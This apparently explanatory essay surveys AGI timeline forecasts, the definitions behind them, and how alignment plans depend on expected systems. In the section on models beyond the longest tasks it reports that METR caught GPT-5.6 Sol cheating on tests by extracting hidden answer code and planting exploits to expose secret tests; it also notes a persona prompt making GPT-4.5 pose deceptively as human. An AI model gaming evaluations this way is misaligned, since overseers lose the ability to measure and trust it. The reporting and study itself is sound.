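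None of these definitions specifies a time horizon, so each forecaster has to guess which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months. The shift comes from his new opinion about what the measurement means, not from a measurement of AI.

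He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. In the simple formula, a three-year horizon of 6,000 working hours was 12.3 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's 70 minutes, so this change alone brings the date forward by about 18 months, three times as much as the new requirement does. The actual AI Futures model instead estimates how capability rises with effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms), simulates how fast effective compute will grow, and lets automation speed up the research. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The simple formula, with a constant four-month doubling time, would give September 2029 for a one-year horizon.

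By August the group had become less confident in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two ways to anchor the model, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI.

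They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

Engineers report uplift from their own jobs, so it avoids the gap between test tasks and real work. But self-reports are unreliable. Uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because enthusiasts were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. If he used it as the current value, the same calculation would give an arrival date of spring 2030.

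The group relates the leading company's annual revenue to Epoch's Capabilities Index and guesses what revenue an automated coder would bring in. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Better models account for only part of this growth, since a company can also earn more by using a larger share of its computers to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement would be more persuasive if separate teams had chosen the inputs without knowing each other's results.

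The forecasters then adjust the model's output using their own judgement. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for shortages of training data and unknown mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead thinks the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 is overconfident and reduces it to 60%. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a long government-imposed pause wouldn't prove them wrong.

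### Clean tasks and messy work

In METR's tasks, the instructions contain everything the worker needs, and a program can check the result. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most jobs aren't like this. It also warns that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when testers judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Across all economically valuable work, METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between fields.

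Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times as long on large, easily checked programming tasks as on METR's suite, and a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If the horizon doubles every four months, AIs would reach a given horizon about 17 months earlier on the easily checked tasks than on METR's suite, and four to six months later on the internal company tasks. Even within software, the arrival date therefore depends on the kind of work a definition of AGI covers as well as the horizon it requires.

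Redwood thinks the gap between METR's tasks and internal ones isn't growing quickly. If so, the gap delays the arrival date by a fixed amount. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that the gap is growing every month. He reports that OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success on real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

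If Naam is right, the formula needs a different doubling time for real work. Suppose a model's horizon is 12 hours on test tasks and doubles every four months, but is six hours on real tasks and doubles every eight months. The test horizon then reaches 167 hours after 15 months, and the real horizon after 38.

Naam's data have the advantage of coming from work that companies wanted done. But they cover only four months, and the mix of tasks that employees give to AI can change as they learn what it is good at. He uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail. A company could test his claim by giving successive models the same set of old internal tasks.

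### Models beyond the longest tasks

Estimates for the newest models are so uncertain partly because the task suite behind these horizons contains no task longer than 30 hours, and partly because models cheat. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how it scored cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its early submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

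| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Date for 167 hours, doubling every 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | October 2027 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | November 2026 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Already passed |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five work years. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, a judgment that fits the lowest figure best.

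Even that figure can't show whether the trend continued. If horizons had kept doubling every 122 days, a model released in late June would have had a horizon of about 27 hours. The estimate of 11.3 hours suggests no growth since Opus 4.6, but its confidence interval includes 27 hours.

On 20 November METR released a larger evaluation, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than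 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results limit what we can infer from a longer horizon. Successive models may keep doubling their horizon on checkable software tasks and still be unable to choose a worthwhile research question. Nobody has a long series of scores for that ability from which to extrapolate it.

### How earlier extrapolations fared

METR's first published trend, in March 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months. Extrapolating at that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 gives a horizon of about three hours for February 2026. The measured horizon was about 12 hours, four times the prediction, at least on METR's tasks. METR had mentioned that growth might have been faster since 2024, but even a four-month doubling time would have given only about seven hours.

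*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the beginning of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% with data up to July, and the group's August update gave a range of 70–90%.

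The scenario allowed 1.75 years from publication to the automated coder. At 65% of that pace, the coder would take 2.7 years and arrive around December 2027, and at 75% it would arrive in mid-2027. Even at the slower pace, the forecast would have missed by only about a year, because the predicted event was so close.

The grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that a worse indicator. Progress was much slower than predicted on AI's contribution to software research, which drives everything in the scenario after 2026. The authors had since lowered their estimate of that contribution at the scenario's start. The scenario also has China consolidating its AI projects in mid-2026, but the group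 saw no sign of this.

The forecasters' own dates have moved a lot. Lifland's earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. He distrusted the model and chose 2030 instead. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 was closer to the truth. By 10 November, he and his colleagues all expected the superhuman AI researcher, an even harder milestone, in 2027.

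### Feedback from AI research

The November change came mainly from a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including scores for three unreleased models, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

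If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would become two months. And if faster research produced better models, which sped up research again, the doubling time would keep shrinking.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 speed-up, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

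The February 2027 result deserves little weight. The observed speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the model was probably wrong about something, and selecting the few simulations that match the speed-up doesn't correct the mistake. The group says it couldn't reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, but several depend on the same few months of data from one company.

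Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic redacted the parts that METR found most useful, saying they could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

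The meaning of "twice as fast" also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, whereas each degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. If later points on Anthropic's index are easier to gain than earlier ones, a model could gain them twice as fast without any acceleration in whatever people care about.

A speed-up of 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, would not surprise some well-informed observers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models could show a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he nevertheless puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027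 at somewhat under 50%, and he worries that some people are overreacting.

Forecasters who add the effect of AI speeding up AI research to a measured trend also risk counting it twice. If AI already speeds up research, today's doubling time includes some of that effect. A model will predict dates that are too early if it treats today's pace as what people would achieve alone and then adds a boost from AI. The AI Futures Project found this assumption in its own model and removed it in its August update.

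More data from inside the companies would help settle how fast AI research is accelerating. It would still be hard to tell whether a milestone had arrived, because the AI Futures definitions depend on what a company would rather do. For example, a company might keep its human researchers for legal reasons after it no longer needed them, so outsiders would see no change when the superhuman AI researcher arrived.

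## What forecasters are asked, and how the wording moves the date

Most public forecasts of AGI use resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a forecasting question. These criteria determine what event people are forecasting, so two forecasters who expect the same progress can give dates decades apart if their questions use different criteria.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing's imitation game is the oldest pass-or-fail test for machine intelligence, and several current forecasting questions include a version of it. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and has to say which is the person.

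Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. Each interrogator chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. The median game had eight messages. Jones and Bergen excluded some games and analysed the remaining 1,023.

| System | How often interrogators took the machine for the human |
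|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

The persona prompt told the model to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and knows little about the world.

Whether a system passes depends on the rule. Jones and Bergen count it as passing if its win rate isn't significantly below 50%, which makes a small test easier to pass. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games (42%) among the online workers. That isn't significantly below 50% over so few games, but the same rate over 760 games would have clearly failed. With the persona, GPT-4.5 would also pass a stricter rule that required a win rate significantly above 50%, because it achieved that in both groups.

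Turing predicted in 1950 that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the human from the machine after five minutes. GPT-4.5 meets that standard even without the persona, since interrogators picked out the human 64% of the time.

Interrogators mostly tested whether a witness seemed like a person. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They did best when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human, so a very knowledgeable machine has to hide what it knows. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and isn't a direct test of intelligence.

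The result is also weak evidence about longer or tougher conversations. The interrogators were laypeople with no reward for judging correctly, and Jones and Bergen suggest trying experts, incentives and more time. The format also matters when interpreting a pass rate. In Jones and Bergen's earlier online test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, below the 66% rate for real people.

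### Bets on harder tests

Forecasters who bet on a Turing test usually want a more demanding one. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity linked to the winner (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The rules leave the detailed procedure to a committee (Kurzweil, 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*), but five-minute chats with students wouldn't settle the bet. A session needs at least three trials, each with a set of interviews followed by a vote of the judges (Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*).

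The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on this bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). In October 2025, forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance of winning. At the same time, the median forecast for when an AI would pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029, which implies only a little over a 50% chance before 2030. The tests sound alike, so either the forecasters saw an important difference in the rules or different people answered the two questions.

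A machine might also be able to pass without anyone finding out. In the discussion under Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader doubts that anyone is planning such a test, while another thinks Long Bets, which hosts the wager, is committed to organising one in 2029. The second trader still expects that nobody will train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's exact terms. That may be too pessimistic, since a short prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 deceptive for five minutes. But Kurzweil could still lose for that reason, which is a risk for anyone who reads the bet as a forecast of ability.

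Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, avoid deception and use ten tasks. AI systems have to be able to do eight by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
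- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary-language description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to manage four of the ten tasks in their bet and experts another two, while the other four are at the limits of the most proficient people. A system that could do the first six would still need two of the last four to reach eight. Almost no human could complete eight tasks, although Marcus and Brundage treat that as evidence of *general* intelligence.

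A system might still pass without writing a great novel. GPT-6 Astra has already formalised a major proof, and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are at least candidates for important discoveries. But the formalisation task is strict, because Marcus and Brundage suggest requiring a system to succeed on all 20 of a set of papers from different areas. A system that translates 95% of such papers correctly would have only a 36% chance of passing, assuming independent results. Astra also once produced a correct proof when researchers had asked it to translate a flawed one, which could count against it on this task.

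The judges can credit a task nobody has attempted if they think a system could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They don't require one system to do everything, but they rule out ten completely separate ones. Brundage pays $20,000 if he loses and Marcus pays $2,000 if he does, so someone who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% sure to take Brundage's side. Both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, which makes the odds weaker evidence of how confident they are. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. They also gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, so their doubts were probably about the hardest tasks and the short deadline.

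In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" based on work instead of conversation. Either a computer or a skilled professional would get a machine with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge would then design several days of work that neither has seen in advance, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

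Ng complains that developers tune their models to fixed benchmarks, and that the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, rewarded programs for faking typing errors. A surprise job would be much harder to prepare for, and would also test learning, which many tests of paid work leave out. But Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system has to pass or how many judges have to agree. A computer that did well as a call-centre operator might fail as a bookkeeper, so one success would be weak evidence of generality.

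### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two widely quoted AGI questions, one about a "weakly general" system and one about the "first general AI system". An older copy of the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called its target simply "AGI". It requires one system to meet four conditions that a typical college-educated person could meet easily.

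| Condition for weakly general AI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Ambiguous. GPT-4.5 passed a short test with the help of a persona |
| Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd challenge, which tests what words such as "it" refer to | Very probably within reach, but few developers still report it |
| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | The mathematics is easy for current models. Outsiders can't check the training data |
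| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, using less than 100 hours of play | Nobody seems to have published an attempt by a leading general model on these terms |

The Loebner contest hasn't run since 2019, so no one can win its silver prize now. Other results are close to the question's conditions but don't quite match them. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a Winograd-style test, and 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that Metaculus gives as the 75th percentile in 2016. But training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than the nine SAT exams the question allows, so a system could be far better at mathematics than the question requires and still fail.

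The "unified" rule is probably a bigger obstacle. The same system has to pass all four tests, so a developer can't combine GPT-4.5's conversations with another program's Atari score. The system should also be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during a game. One trader in Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet "no" because of the Atari game and the "unified" rule.

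The question about the first general AI system has harder conditions. The first, as copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio. On Metaculus, the system must also assemble a detailed model car from instructions using suitable robotic hardware, solve 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark on the first try, and average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.

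No system seems to have met the conversation or model-car conditions in public. The MMLU condition may be harder to meet than it looks. In 2024 Gema and colleagues found errors, such as wrong answer keys and unclear wording, in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so a system that knew virology perfectly might score below 75% in that subject.

But some people think a system could meet all these conditions without being AGI. A handful of traders, using play money, put the chance of that at 76% in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* The market's creator was worried about a rigid model that couldn't create new abilities for itself.

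### Why the weak-AGI date went back and forth

Metaculus forecasters moved their median for weakly general AI later during a year in which models improved quickly.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Time still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

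(The 2025 values come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and, for October, from a later copy of the same question by Anthony (2020). The October 2026 value is from Metaculus' list of questions.)

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the median moved 16 months later. The passage of time alone could explain 11 of those months, which leaves five to explain. If a forecaster thinks the event is equally likely in every month, and 11 months pass without it, she still expects to wait as long as before, so her median date moves 11 months later.

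Conditions that nobody tests could partly explain later forecasts. If the question can't resolve until someone tests a language model on *Montezuma's Revenge*, better models won't bring that much closer, and a forecaster who realises this will choose a later date. But instead of a demonstration, Metaculus also accepts a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system could meet the criteria. OpenAI could therefore have forced a decision on the question by making that claim in a blog post. If people dispute such a claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

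The latest change also suggests that the conditions don't explain everything. Between July and October 2026, the median moved almost a year earlier, although the criteria hadn't changed. GPT-6 Astra came out in that period, and forecasters were probably responding to it. Over the same months, their median for the first general AI system moved from October 2032 to 8 November 2030. The conditions probably made the dates somewhat later, but forecasters were still paying attention to capabilities.

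The lower quartile of the October forecast is 23 September 2026, so forecasters gave a 25% chance that the event had happened before then, although the question was still open a month later. This can make sense, because Metaculus dates the event to the first public description of a qualifying system, even if judges only later decide that it qualifies. Some forecasters may think that Astra or an earlier model already qualifies. Others may not have updated old forecasts.

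Another Metaculus question shows how much wording matters. Forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Adding this to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the general one. Still, we would hardly expect superintelligence to come before general AI. The wording helps explain this order, because the "general" system has to be able to assemble a model car.

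### Markets on an announcement

A question can avoid all these conditions by relying on a company's announcement. In April 2026, Solflare offered a market, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, that pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source for settling it. Traders gave a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

Whether OpenAI has announced AGI is easy to check, but the company might build AGI and call it by another name, or announce AGI without building it. Employees may also know in advance what their company plans to say. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* describes companies rushing to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets.

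The September 2026 statements tested the market's wording. Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived couldn't settle the market, because he runs Nvidia, not OpenAI. Greg Brockman's remarks are a harder case, because he is OpenAI's president and said he personally thought AGI was here. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". On a strict reading, his remarks were an executive's opinion, not a company announcement.

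Bettors don't seem to have treated the matter as settled. On 7 September, a headline from Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) was still about what they expected OpenAI to announce before 2027. An earlier Metaculus question, on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, had resolved to no without much difficulty. Brockman's remarks show that a company can get headlines by coming close to claiming AGI while leaving the formal question open.

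### Surveys of experts

Wording also affects how researchers answer surveys. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

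An occupation consists of tasks, including the task of coordinating the others, so a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap can't come from one group being generally more optimistic about AI.

Part of the gap may come from the questions asked before the occupation version. Before answering it, respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a difficult job could easily make total automation seem more distant. The gap is larger than the change produced by several years of progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline* (2026), the expert median moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in 2023, a shift of 14 years, or about a fifth of the gap.

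The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more exact definition. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

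The institute asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer in both groups was 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree by 2100, but people often quote it as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The median chance that the panel won't agree by 2100 is 20%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, and interpolating between the experts' 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

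The definition accounts for some of the delay. It applies the minimum rule to occupations, so one profession in which AI does badly would delay the date. A footnote in the institute's post gives a different definition, which requires a system to beat *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard for each task but would allow the system to fail completely in a small profession. A reader of the post can't tell how much the second wording influenced the answers.

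The same survey offers some evidence that the experts expect dramatic change before AGI in this sense. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039. The difference might partly come from comparing a mean with medians, but it fits the idea that AI could transform society while still being worse than good professionals in a few occupations.

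### Disagreement about definitions and disagreement about progress

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives a much earlier date. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. He had said it was five to ten years away in December 2025, and around 2030 in May 2026.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
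|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system meets four fairly easy conditions | September 2027 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | "AGI", with no test attached | 2028–2029 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system meets four harder conditions, including assembly | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if ever before 2100 |
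| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if ever before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

The gap of about 20 years between Hassabis and the experts probably reflects some disagreement about how fast AI will improve. But Hassabis wasn't answering the institute's question, so nobody knows what date he would give for the last non-physical occupation, or the experts for his idea of AGI. He says AI still needs several things, including continuous learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning. A system could have all of those and still be worse than a 90th-percentile professional in some fields. Hassabis also acknowledges that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI seriously, so his statements aren't purely forecasts.

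To isolate disagreement about progress, we need different people to answer the same question. For example, the institute asked three groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups had the same definition, so the nine-year gap reflects disagreement about progress, and perhaps differences in how well people understood the question.

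Later measurements can also show which forecasters were closer. When the survey began, the longest measured time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast therefore looks too low, which is some reason to suspect that their AGI date is too late. But this is only one forecast about software, and AI could still be slow to master every other profession.

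To isolate the effect of definitions, the same people would have to answer different questions. The AI Impacts survey came close by assigning questions at random, and the forecasts differed by 69 years. On Metaculus, where many of the same people probably answered both questions, the harder conditions add only about three years. This may be because Metaculus forecasters expect fast progress, so they expect AI to pass even a much harder test soon after the easier one. People who expect slow progress would forecast a longer delay from the same change of wording.

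Asking Hassabis, the expert panel and a group of superforecasters to give a date for each of the same five definitions would help show why their forecasts differ. Their present dispute would be mostly about wording if their dates for each definition matched, and about AI progress if the dates stayed as far apart as they are now. No such survey seems to exist. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reviews five kinds of expert forecast, finds that every group has shortened its estimates but that none is especially reliable.

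### What precise criteria gain and lose

Precise wording makes it possible to tell which forecasts were wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a list of old forecasts. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The reviewer rated this only "mostly false", because AI's uneven abilities made the claim hard to judge. Victor Taelin, a programmer, had predicted AGI by the end of 2025, but he defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The reviewer rated his forecast false without qualification. Taelin's definition is too narrow for most purposes, but it allowed a clear answer.

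A dated prediction can also be informative when it is wrong. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, during 2025. None did, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced that a different model had produced a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof holds up, McLau was wrong about the date but much closer than someone who thought it would take decades.

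Precise criteria become outdated. When Metaculus opened its weak question in January 2020, the four conditions looked like a reasonable sample of what machines couldn't do. By 2026 models had made important progress in research mathematics, but the question still depended on a defunct chatbot contest and an Atari game from 1984. Rewriting the conditions would make them more sensible but would change the question for people who had already made forecasts. Metaculus could avoid part of this problem by paying someone to run the four tests on a leading model every year. Forecasters would then at least know that a capable system would be tested.

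The main alternative is to leave more to judges. The judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet can recognise an ability that nobody has demonstrated, and they can reject a trick that meets only the literal wording of a task. But they may disagree about whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar, and neither bettor can know their decision in advance. A forecast that depends on judges is partly a forecast of their opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts this when it asks whether most of its own panel will agree that AGI exists.

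## How alignment programmes depend on the system they expect

Alignment researchers prepare for AI systems that don't exist yet, so they have to guess what those systems will be like. A definition of AGI often contains that guess. Someone who expects one very capable model will study how to train and supervise it, while someone who expects millions of limited programs to trade with each other will study the rules for that trade. Both have to postpone some problems, and new evidence can show that they chose the wrong ones.

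### One highly capable system

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explicitly targets "Exceptional AGI", which is Level 4 in *Levels of AGI*. A system at this level performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues treat the level as an illustration, since different abilities make different severe harms possible and the risks won't all appear at once.

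They make five assumptions, and each affects what they work on.

| Assumption | Effect on the research |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using current methods, which rely on learning, search and growing amounts of computing power and data | Safeguards should fit the way developers already train models |
| AI won't stop improving at human level | People will need AI's help to supervise AI |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030 | Developers should be able to introduce safeguards at short notice |
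| AI may speed up its own development | AI may have to do some of the safety research |
| Gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't cause large, sudden jumps in ability | Researchers can test safeguards step by step and leave far more capable systems for later |

Progress could still be fast under the last assumption. If AI did ten years' worth of research in one year, ten years' worth of progress could follow in that year.

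Shah and colleagues focus on two kinds of severe risk: misuse, in which a person tells the AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. They leave out honest mistakes by AI, which they expect ordinary safety engineering to make rare. They also leave out "structural" risks, because a developer can rarely fix those alone. These risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

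Shah and colleagues would counter misuse by testing models for dangerous abilities and keeping those abilities away from people who might abuse them. Their first priority against misalignment is amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI's work. For example, developers could train two copies of a model to show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If one answer contains a mistake that the judge would miss, training rewards the other copy for explaining it. Ideally, the judge would reach the same verdict as someone who understood every reason behind the answer and had unlimited time to think. They would also train models on situations that cause failures, because a model that behaves well in familiar situations may misbehave in new ones.

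This leaves less room for slower work, such as formal proofs about AI systems and the theory of idealised agents. Shah and colleagues think such work deserves investment but doubt that it will be ready in time. They also postpone work on superintelligence, on AI that edits its own parameters, and on goal drift, in which a model learns so much while running that its goals change.

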